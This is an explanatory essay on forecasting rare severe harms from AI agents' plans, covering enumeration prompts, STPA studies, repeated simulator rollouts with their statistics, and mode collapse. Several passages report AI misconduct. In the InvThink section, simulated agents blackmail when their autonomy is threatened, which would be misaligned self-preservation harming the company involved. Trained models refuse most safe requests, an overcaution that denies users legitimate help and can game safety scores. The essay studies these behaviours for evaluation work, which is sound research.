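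A probability floor of 1 in 10,000 excludes the attack but keeps the lost records. A floor of 1 in 100 excludes both, and the answer might be that the deletion script crashes. The phrase "could plausibly happen" leaves the floor unspecified, and a reader can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Stating a number is clearer, but it helps only if the model can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 event from a 1 in 100,000 one. A developer who doubts that it can could ask for the worst outcome at several floors and compare the answers.

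### What a grid does for rare causes

A grid gives a rare cause as much space as a common one. In the payroll example, misdirected salaries accounted for 1% of failures, so forty independent reasons from a pre-mortem prompt would include them 33% of the time. A forty-entry grid with an entry for "payments go to the wrong accounts" would probably include them on every run. But if the plan's description ends when the software produces the payment file, the grid may lack that entry, and misdirected salaries would then almost never appear.

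The model will still tend to fill in each entry with a typical case. For payments to the wrong accounts, that might be one employee whose salary bounces back from a closed account. Permanently losing a whole month's salaries is a rare version of the same failure, so the model can miss it even when the grid has the right entry. Asking for the worst plausible outcome of each entry, instead of one for the whole plan, would address this but would also make the list more alarming.

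The order of the list matters too, because people often read only the top. Engineers have traditionally ranked FMEA entries by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Misdirected salaries might score 10, 1 and 5, for a total of 50, and so rank below a late launch that scores 4, 6 and 5, for a total of 120. Sorting by severity first is better for finding tail harms because it puts the misdirected salaries above the late launch.

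### InvThink

*InvThink* applies enumeration to a model's own answers. Before responding to a request, the model works through three steps:

1. It lists specific ways in which its answer could lead to harm.
2. It explains the consequences of each harm.
3. It writes constraints that would prevent those harms.

The model then writes an answer that follows the constraints. This method doesn't use a grid. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples of this reasoning as training data, it listed an average of only 2.4 harms per request.

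They tested the prompt, without any training, on TRIDENT and on a set of insider-threat scenarios. TRIDENT contains 2,652 harmful requests that test professional ethics in law, medicine and finance, and three judge models score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. In the insider-threat scenarios, the model acts as an agent in a simulated company where its goals conflict with the company's or its autonomy is threatened. The score is the share of trials in which it takes a harmful action such as blackmail. The SafetyPrompt baseline adds an explicit safety instruction.

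| Model | Test | No added prompt | SafetyPrompt | InvThink prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TRIDENT harmfulness | 3.15 | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TRIDENT harmfulness | 3.38 | 2.64 | 2.17 |
| Qwen-3-8B | TRIDENT harmfulness | 3.12 | 2.39 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-7B | Insider-threat rate | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Insider-threat rate | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Insider-threat rate | 7% | 6% | 2% |

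On TRIDENT, the InvThink prompt beats SafetyPrompt for all three models. For Qwen-3-8B, the safety instruction accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement and the three steps for the rest. The insider-threat differences are less certain because the baseline rates are so low.

These are small models, but with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, safety scores clustered at 70–73% whether the prompt was InvThink, SafetyPrompt or plain step-by-step reasoning. So stronger models may gain little from the list, perhaps because they already consider the same harms without it.

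All these scores measure the safety of the final answer, not whether the model listed the right harms. A model could list three irrelevant dangers, become cautious and refuse, and still score well on TRIDENT, because every TRIDENT request is harmful and refusing never lowers the score.

One example in the paper does show the lists themselves. Someone asks Qwen3-8B how to make a strong chemical reaction with kitchen items. When the model's context contains only a list of harms, with entries such as "Enabling Dangerous Experiments", it still describes how bleach and vinegar produce chlorine gas, while warning never to try it. When the context also explains that household chemicals can give off toxic fumes if mixed, the model suggests baking soda and vinegar. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the problem with filling in a grid. The category "data loss" fits almost any plan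 involving a server, and it becomes a useful forecast only with details of which data would be lost and how.

### Over-refusal after InvThink training

The researchers checked for excessive caution only in the models they had trained to use the method. They used XSTest, which includes safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the written examples, refused 98% of the safe requests. Qwen-3-8B, which also went through reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers, refused 36.1%, and adding a penalty for needless refusals lowered this to 32.0%. The paper gives no refusal rate for the prompt alone, so we don't know how many false alarms accompany the gains in the table above.

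A control experiment weakens the case that listing harms made the trained models safe. The researchers rewrote the training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, keeping the requests and total length the same. A model trained on these was just as safe as one trained on the harm lists, and it also refused 98% of the safe requests. The experiment shows that a model can get a good safety score through refusal alone, but it can't settle whether listing harms helps, because two models that refuse nearly everything will look equally safe whatever they list.

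### Matching hazards to losses

To measure recall and precision directly, researchers have to compare a model's output with a reference list. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did this for one step of STPA. They took 75 hazard-loss pairs from five worked examples in the STPA handbook and asked GPT-4o whether the hazard in each pair could lead to the loss. They treated the handbook's links as the correct answers.

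| System | Pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | 16 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Aircraft | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Radiation therapy | 16 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Military aviation | 21 | 90.4% | 100% |
| Automotive | 8 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect recall is less impressive given how many pairs the model linked wrongly. The published percentages imply that in the military example it linked all 21 pairs, 19 of them correctly, and so did no better than a program that links every pair. Across the three systems where it made errors, the model linked 9 of the 19 pairs that the handbook leaves unlinked, a false-alarm rate of 47%.

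Some of these false alarms were probably correct. The handbook does not link the hazard "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" to the loss that covers injury to a patient or nonpatient, though it clearly should. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found several omissions like this, so the true precision is higher than the table shows. But they found them by rechecking only the model's apparent errors, which could raise its score but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the pairs that both the model and the handbook had left unlinked, where any missed link would have lowered recall.

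The task also supplied the hazard and the loss, so it tested flagging harms but not generating them. The results suggest that a judge shown possible harms will rarely dismiss real ones but will accept many that experts would reject.

### Rating what a model lists

The same researchers then had GPT-4o write its own entries. They gave it a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe actions and 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful and 1 as correct but useless.

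Such ratings resemble precision but seem to overstate it. The supplied list included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios used them. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, though none concerns an aircraft's brakes. The ratings also don't measure recall, because nobody counted the failures the model left out.

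Evaluations of whole analyses have been less favourable. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA with ChatGPT to automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management, and concluded that using ChatGPT without human intervention may be inadequate. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses on their own and found weaknesses in both. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) still calls for better prompts, fine-tuning and reasoning to make the results reliable. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose having a model automate part of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps.

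*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* is the closest of these evaluations to consequence forecasting. It uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios to test how well models identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. It concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

### Who draws the grid

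When a model writes a free-form list, it can skip part of the plan without anyone noticing. Fraunhofer IKS warns in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that simple "list hazards" prompts often give inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and STPA failure type. The model must fill each slot with either an unsafe action or a reason why that failure type does not apply.

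This guarantees that the list covers the grid, but the program builds the grid from controllers and actions that the model supplies. If the model leaves the backup job out of its description of the server, the program will never create a slot for it. When five models analysed the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing controller), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, although both analyses were complete by the program's definition.

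Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models' analyses raised themes from eight safety rules they had derived using STPA. The rules were for AI tools that write safety analyses, and included logging every call to the model and treating outside text as untrusted. Models analysed the analysis tool itself, and a program searched the results for keywords related to each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered three. The two Claude models also covered all eight for a separate code-review assistant, whose description did not mention logging, fixed model versions or malicious instructions hidden in text.

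The prompt in these tests contained the eight rules, so some of those hazards may have come from the rules rather than the method. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the weaker pair covered more of the themes without the rules (an average of 4.7 over three runs) than with them (3.0). Still, the reference list came from an STPA of the same kind of tool, so the score would not show a hazard that STPA tends to overlook, because it would be missing from both the list and the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from human experts.

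### Incident records as a reference

Records of real accidents avoid some of this circularity, because they do not depend on what an analyst thought of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares risks reported by AI developers with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm, and with 967 risks from a repository compiled by researchers. The same comparison would work for a language model's list of risks.

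Consumer products are another possible source of test cases. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) had models such as ChatGPT identify failure modes and fill in FMEA tables for six products. These were commonly recalled types of product, according to the Society for Risk Analysis (*Can AI Analyze Risks Better than Professional Risk Analysts?*, 2025). *RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of US product recalls for risk analysis with language models. A researcher could give a model the description of a product as it was before a recall, ask for the product's failure modes and check whether they include the actual defect.

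This would measure recall for harms that really happened, but three problems would remain:

- A famous accident is probably in the model's training data, so naming it may be a matter of memory. Testing on accidents that happened after the model's training ended would avoid this.
- Incident databases suffer from reporting bias, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes. A company that quietly loses its old records may never appear in one.
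- An incident record can't show that a warning was false. If a harm follows one action in a thousand and people have taken the action two hundred times, there is an 82% chance that it has never happened.

Incidents are therefore better for measuring misses than for measuring false alarms. Measuring false alarms would still require closely matched harmless versions of the harmful cases, as in the office tasks of Zhou and colleagues.

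### Better lists or longer ones

Enumeration produces more entries. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. Reading the scenarios at two minutes each would take more than ten hours. As with pre-mortems, a fair test has to compare lists of equal length.

Tetteh and colleagues described their own tool to a model at three levels of detail without changing its components. A 490-word description produced 80 unsafe actions covering all eight themes, while a 227-word description produced 48 covering three. That is 10 themes per hundred entries against about 6, so much of the apparent gain in coverage came from the longer list. Asking for more harms also brings diminishing returns. *InvThink* asked Qwen-2.5 models for between 1 and 11 lines of reasoning about harm, and the safety of mid-sized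 models stopped improving after about seven. The 32-billion-parameter model did best with two to five and then got slightly worse.

Long lists may still be worth accepting. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that in a laboratory, a false alarm causes some friction while a missed hazard can cause a catastrophe, so even a system with mediocre detection rates is worth having if it detects what people overlook. This argument is persuasive for a chemist who reads one list before a dangerous experiment, but much weaker for an agent that takes thousands of routine actions a day, because nobody will read 320 scenarios for each of them.

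None of the studies above measures how often enumeration finds a rare severe harm that a plain prompt of the same length would have missed. Based on the arithmetic, enumeration should help when the harm belongs to a neglected part of the plan, but much less when the harm is an unusual version of a familiar failure or needs several failures at once. In those last two cases, most of the extra entries will be ordinary problems, and the worst-case prompt looks better suited. Until someone tests the two prompts on the same plans, a sensible compromise is to list the plan's main steps, ask for the worst plausible outcome of each, and then ask for the worst outcome of the whole plan.

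## Drawing many rollouts

A developer can also look for rare harms without asking about failure, by running the same simulator on the same plan many times and having a judge check each rollout for a severe harm. Nobody has to think of the harm beforehand, but it has to occur in at least one rollout, and the judge has to notice it.

### How many rollouts it takes

Let p be the probability that a single rollout contains the harm. One rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

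1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single rollout shows the harm, is 0.001, then 100 rollouts have a 9.5% chance of showing it at least once, and 1,000 have a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes 2,995 rollouts, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a developer sees no harm in n rollouts. The largest p that would still produce no harm 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on p is about 3% after 100 rollouts without harm and about 0.1% after 3,000.

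This bound is weaker than it may sound. If a developer tested 1,000 plans that each had a p of exactly 0.1%, about 50 would produce no severe consequences in 3,000 rollouts.

In the earlier backup example, a single rollout had a 0.00004 probability of giving a correct warning, after accounting for the judge's misses. It would therefore take about 75,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct warning.

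### The simulator's probability and the world's

The main limitation of repeated sampling is that p describes the simulator. The formula does not include the occurrence probability, which is what the developer cares about.

Suppose the backup loss follows one deletion in 1,000, but the simulator generates it in only one rollout in 10,000. At the true rate, 2,995 rollouts would give a 95% chance of seeing the loss, but at the simulator's rate they give a 26% chance. Reaching 95% then takes about 29,960 rollouts. If the simulator never generates the loss, drawing more rollouts won't find it.

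An empty sample therefore bounds only the simulator's probability. To bound the occurrence probability, the developer would also need to know how far the simulator might understate it. If the simulator's probability is too low by a factor of at most c, the bound becomes 3c/n. With c = 10, 3,000 clean rollouts are consistent with an occurrence probability as high as 1%, which in the backup example would mean an expected loss of 50 units for 1 unit of convenience. Measuring c is hardest for the rarest harms, because it takes thousands of real deletions to learn how often one goes badly.

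Some common sampling settings can reduce a harm's generation probability to zero, because they discard the least likely tokens at every step.

### How accurate simulators are about hazards

Nobody appears to have measured how often a language model simulator generates a harm that follows one in a thousand real actions. The closest tests cover ordinary outcomes and fairly common hazards.

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as simulators of software, games and other environments. Each model saw the history of an interaction and a final action, and predicted the response. The researchers then compared the prediction with the real response. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.57% of the 1,632 items correct, and there were 631 items that no model got right. On average, models were right 43.49% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 5.10% of the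 time when it changed something it did not name. The backup deletion is an action of the second kind, because the command names some old archives but damages the company's ability to restore its database.

In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a player's crafting command would succeed, but the game rejected it because earlier turns had used up a quota. If a simulator similarly fails to account for a failed backup job, most of its rollouts may share the error.

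The 5.10% figure probably overstates the problem for harm forecasts. Nearly all of those items are long synthetic audits, and a prediction fails if any value in it is wrong. A rollout could get several file counts wrong and still show the data loss. The models also had only one attempt per item, and more samples might have included the right answer. But each item covers a single step, and errors can build up over a full rollout.

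Refusals can also make a sample look free of severe consequences. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the 1,632 items. Nearly all the refusals in the study came from safeguards against cyber misuse, which can also block harmless requests. A developer should count refusals separately, because a refused rollout is not evidence that the plan is safe.

Simulators can predict hazards well in narrow settings. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. They simulated every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and positioning error to get the exact probability of each of 12 outcomes. On new layouts, the model's predicted hazard probability was off by an average of 2.4 percentage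 points. When the layouts varied the distance to the table's edge, the average error was 29.0 points, hardly better than the 31.3 points from always predicting the same value.

Even the good result is weak evidence about tail harms. With 80 combinations, any outcome that occurs has a probability of at least 1.25%, and a model that gave 0% to a 1-in-1,000 hazard would be off by only 0.1 percentage points. A simulator can also overestimate how likely events are. When Shi and colleagues trained the model further on comparisons between outcomes, it shifted 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced.

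Driving is another narrow setting with good results. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a language model that predicts traffic on a roundabout missed 7.5% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 1.1% of safe ones. A method that assumes vehicles keep their speed and direction missed 29% and wrongly flagged 13%. The language model considers every likely action of the other vehicle but could still miss a very unlikely one.

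### A hundred runs on Linux kernel code

The best-known demonstration of what repeated sampling can find comes from code review. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on a serious flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed security flaw.) He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and told it to prefer reporting nothing over a false positive. He ran the same prompt 100 times.

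The model found the flaw in 8 runs, and in another 66 it concluded that there was no bug. Heelan describes "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives, which brings the total to 102. He switches from counting runs to counting reports, so a run or two may have produced more than one report, but he does not explain the difference.

At a rate of 8%, a single run has a 92% chance of missing the flaw, while 36 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. By the rule of three, Sonnet 3.5's true rate could be as high as 3%, so these runs don't show that it can't find the flaw, or even that it is worse at finding it than Sonnet 3.7.

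Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Among the other outputs, he found a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about, which turned out to be real and is now CVE-2025-37899. He estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. Willison (2025), in a link post also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gives 1 in 100 as the rate for the new flaw, but Heelan gives that figure for the known flaw and no count for the new one.

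The suggested repairs also differed between runs. Some contained the same mistake as Heelan's own fix for the first flaw, while the output of other runs identified this fix as incomplete.

The union of many runs keeps every distinct finding from any of them. Heelan's experiment shows that a union can contain severe problems that nearly every individual run misses. However, the experiment was on code review, where the flaw is in the code on every run, so the 8% is only the probability that the model reports it. An expert can also confirm a report by studying the code, but there is no equivalent way to confirm a rollout in which the company loses its records, because the loss is only one of many things that might happen.

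### Diminishing returns

All the code in Heelan's first test contained a real flaw, so the test doesn't show how often o3 would wrongly flag sound code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measures both missed defects and false alarms. An AI auditor read 110 defective increments of code and 150 correct ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective increments, and pooling all the flags from eight readings raised this to 30.0%. Pooling also raised the share of correct increments wrongly flagged, from about 4.5% (calculated from the published ratios) to 16.0%.

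If the auditor had a 10.7% chance of flagging each defective increment on each reading, it would have flagged 1 − 0.893^8 = 60% of them over eight readings. The real figure was half that because some defects are much easier to spot than others. More readings don't help with defects that the auditor always catches or never catches.

The same thing would happen with harms. Suppose half of all harms have a 20% chance of appearing in a rollout and the other half have no chance. The average is 10%, and with p = 10% the formula predicts that ten rollouts will show 65% of the harms. They will show only 45%, and no number of rollouts will show more than 50%. The formula works for one harm with a known p, but it overstates coverage when p is an average over many harms.

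Samples that resemble one another also add less than independent ones would. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten inexpensive models each make four passes looking for 95 known flaws. A single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found over four passes. Repeated passes agreed with one another more than independent draws would have, even after the analysis adjusted for differences between models and between flaws. Over four passes, a reviewer would have had to read three to four findings for each known flaw. The researchers work for a company that develops this kind of flaw scanner, and did not measure a false-positive rate.

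A developer can estimate what one more run would add by counting the findings that have appeared only once. Across the audit's eight readings, the auditor flagged 17 defective increments in only one reading each. Each of these had a one-in-eight chance of falling in the last reading, so that reading added about two new increments (17/8) on average. When nearly every harm in a set of rollouts has appeared several times, more rollouts will probably add little, though the list may still be far from complete.

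In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times with identical settings, at about $161 per scan. Each scan reported 125–147 suspected flaws. Together, the scans reported 243 distinct suspected flaws, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. The second scan added an average of 32 new findings, the third 18, and later ones fewer.

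Developers later disclosed 21 real flaws in that version of Pillow. A typical scan reported one of them, and ten scans combined reported four. Fixed rules determine which parts of the code the model examines, and the model never examined the code containing 16 of the 21 flaws. For those 16, p was zero, so rerunning the model could not have helped.

### Any run, majority or k of n

After many runs, a developer needs a rule for deciding what counts as a warning. The any-run rule counts any claim that appears in at least one run. A k-of-n rule requires at least k of the n runs to make the same claim, and a majority rule sets k just above half of n. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a scanner for web applications, reports two recall figures, one counting flaws found by any of five runs and the other counting only flaws found by all five.

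To illustrate the trade-off with Heelan's rates, suppose each of ten independent runs has an 8% chance of naming the real flaw and a 28% chance of making a false claim. Voting removes false claims only if they differ from one another. Heelan does not say whether his did, so the table shows both extremes, with the false claims all different or all the same.

| Rule | Names the real flaw | False alarm, if every false report makes the same claim | False alarm, if every false report is different |
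|---|---|---|---|
| Any run | 57% | 96% | 96% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 19% | 82% | 12% |
| Majority (at least 6) | 0.004% | 3% | almost 0% |

Reporting a flaw whenever any run finds one gives the best recall but almost guarantees a false alarm. Requiring a majority of runs to agree would almost always miss the flaw, since two thirds of o3's runs concluded that there was no bug.

An intermediate rule works much better with more runs, provided that the false claims differ from one another. With 100 runs and a threshold of five, the real flaw passes 91% of the time, and the chance of any false alarm is about 9%. This works because the real flaw appears in 8% of runs, while any single false claim appears in 1%. If all the false reports make the same claim, that claim is more common than the real flaw and more likely to pass any threshold.

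Whether real findings recur more often than false ones therefore has to be tested. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. They used findings from a scanner made by their employer, Snyk, as the reference. Discarding every model finding that did not appear in all five runs would have kept 134 of the 158 that matched the reference (85%) and 22 of the 161 that did not (14%).

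But some unmatched findings were probably real. In one program, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's scanner had apparently missed. In another, all 25 raised a false alarm about a similar flaw in a mock function that never queries a database. A unanimous vote would keep both findings. The matched findings were also mostly easy for the models, but a unanimous vote would almost always discard a flaw that appears in 8% of runs.

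The alternative is to keep every finding from any run and then check each one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had each model recheck its own findings in a separate session before further review. They ran each configuration twice, and an average run found 68–91% of the flaws that its model found across both runs, so a second run still added flaws after the checks. The checks have to be good at rejecting false positives. *MultiVer* (2026), which combines several agents for high recall, missed 18 of 100 vulnerable code samples but also flagged 86 of 102 samples in which the flaw had been fixed.

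Counting the rollouts that end in harm is more useful than taking a majority vote. Voting suits code review because the flaw is either there or not, but a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should be absent from 999 of 1,000 rollouts, so a vote would return the typical outcome. If three of 3,000 rollouts end in a loss, the estimated generation probability is about 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.3%. If the simulator is accurate, the developer can use this estimate to calculate the expected loss.

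Voting does suit the judge, since each rollout either contains a severe harm or doesn't. The judge has to be very accurate, because the coverage formula applies to false alarms too. If it wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 1,000, 2,995 rollouts of a harmless plan have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At an error rate of 1%, 3,000 rollouts of the backup deletion would produce about 30 false alarms and two or three correct flags. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the value of simulated futures will depend more on recognising the ones that matter than on generating more of them.

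Having several judges read each flagged rollout would remove some of these errors with little extra work, since most rollouts would need only one reading. But judges that make the same mistake will raise the same false alarm, as all 25 runs did about the mock database function.

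## Getting rollouts that differ from one another

A hundred rollouts of the backup deletion can contain only a handful of different outcomes. In most of them, the nightly job starts working again and the disk has space to spare, and only the file names and sizes change. This is mode collapse, which sets in during post-training, when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. According to *PRISM* (2026), repeated samples then resemble one another, and rare outputs become harder to discover. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematical proofs, where repeated sampling helps only if the reasoning differs between samples.

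Some repetition among rollouts is correct, because nearly every real deletion goes well. Repetition becomes a problem when mode collapse makes the model generate failures far less often than they actually occur.

A developer can make rollouts more varied by raising the temperature (the randomness with which the model picks each token), changing the premises in the prompt (the starting facts, actors or hazards), or using several models.

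### Why training favours the typical answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to typicality bias, a tendency of the people who rate a model's answers to prefer familiar text. They write the rating of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref is the probability that the base model, the model before post-training, gives to the answer. If α is positive, raters reward an answer for being typical. Standard training maximises this rating minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under that objective is

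π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the exponential term cancels, and their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to a power γ greater than 1. Suppose the base model gives the tidy ending of the backup story a probability of 99.9% and the data loss 0.1%, and raters like both equally. With γ = 1.5, the probability of the data loss falls to about 1 in 32,000, and with γ = 2 it falls to about 1 in a million. Near-ties are probably common in forecasting, because raters can't yet know which of several plausible stories will come true.

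To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

The bias is real, but it doesn't seem to be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training one 70-billion-parameter model, and the larger drop came before the model had learned from any ratings. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

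### How far temperature can help

A model gives every possible next token a score. Sampling divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature brings the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to those of likely ones.

Raising the temperature does little when the scores are far apart. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Before the swap, the scores for A and B differed by 14.75 on a natural-log scale. At a temperature of 1, B would appear about once in 2.5 million calls, and at 2, the highest setting the provider allows, about once in 1,600. Producing the requested 70/30 split would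 take a temperature of about 17.

A rollout is much longer than one letter, so a random choice could change the story at many more points. But a higher temperature increases randomness at all of them, which makes garbled commands and contradictory dates more likely as well as unexpected failures.

### Asking for one answer or for the whole spread

Jang and colleagues then tried to fix the sampling with prompts. They gave GPT-4o five tasks with stated target probabilities, including flipping a fair coin and picking a number from 1 to 5. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target, so 0 is a perfect match.

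| Prompt | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's past answers and how far they missed | 0.47 |
| Apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the past misses in the third person | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and tells the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Tells the model to reason step by step | 0.43 |
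| Gives an algorithm based on drawing a random number | 0.48 |
| Requests a list of 20 answers in one call | 0.03 |
| Requests the probabilities, from which a program then draws | 0.03 |

Only the two prompts that requested the whole distribution, rather than one answer per call, worked. The algorithm failed partly because the model did not generate its numbers randomly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

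The two successes are less impressive because the prompt had already stated the proportions. The entries in each list also weren't independent draws. Ten separate lists put them in almost the same order, so a developer who requests ten lists of outcomes may get almost the same list each time. Even if a list of 20 matched the true proportions, it would include a 1-in-1,000 harm at most 2% of the time.

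A test on opinion surveys is more informative, because the prompt did not contain the answer. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each of 100 Pew Research Center questions as 100 different people. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey, while a single request for the percentages had an error of 0.22. In a smaller test, 57 of 100 combinations of person and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Jang and colleagues warn that simulations using such agents may understate tail behaviour.

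### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues' method makes use of this ability to describe a spread. It works as follows:

1. The prompt requests several answers in one reply, usually five, each with a numerical probability.
2. It can also tell the model to sample from the tails of the distribution, keeping only answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
3. The developer repeats the request until there are enough answers, either in new conversations or by requesting five more in the same one.
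4. In a step-by-step simulation, a program picks one of the answers and the model continues from there.

For the backup deletion, the prompt could be:

> Describe five different things that could happen after the agent deletes the old backups, and give the probability of each. Sample from the tails of the distribution, so that each probability is below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a mode-collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a distribution that resembles the variety in its pretraining text.

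On poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, measured by the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. Lowering the threshold increased diversity further. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and raising the temperature could add to the effect.

With the basic version, six of the nine models wrote poems that scored lower on quality than with a plain request, although two of those drops were under a point. The largest drop was for Llama-3.1-70B, from 48.7 to 41.5. Requesting further answers in the same conversation avoided most of this loss, and eight of the nine models then scored higher than with the plain request.

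Most of the benefit seems to come from requesting many answers at once, and it is less clear that adding probabilities helps much. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per question. GPT-4.1 covered 9% of the correct answers with a plain request, 61% when it wrote lists without probabilities, and 66% when it wrote lists with them. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), adding probabilities to a request for up to 100 answers lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92.4% to 93.8%.

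These coverage tests come as close as any study in this section to measuring recall of harms. The other studies measure how much texts differ or how well answers match a known distribution. Listing US states is much easier than finding harms, though, because every state is familiar and the model doesn't have to work anything out. A model that lists 45 states could still miss the one way a particular server can lose its data.

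### What the stated probabilities refer to

The probability that Verbalized Sampling asks a model to write beside each outcome can be mistaken for an occurrence probability, but it is closer to a generation probability, meaning how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Zhang and colleagues checked the numbers in that sense by having Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities. The averages closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

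How often a type of disaster appears in text has the same reporting bias as incident databases. A model that relied on this frequency would overestimate the likelihood of ransomware attacks, which make the news, and underestimate that of backup losses that get little coverage.

The 0.10 probability threshold has a similar problem, because almost any detailed story falls below it, including one in which the agent frees exactly 412 gigabytes and everything goes well. To exclude routine outcomes, a prompt has to apply the threshold to a type of event, such as "permanent loss of records".

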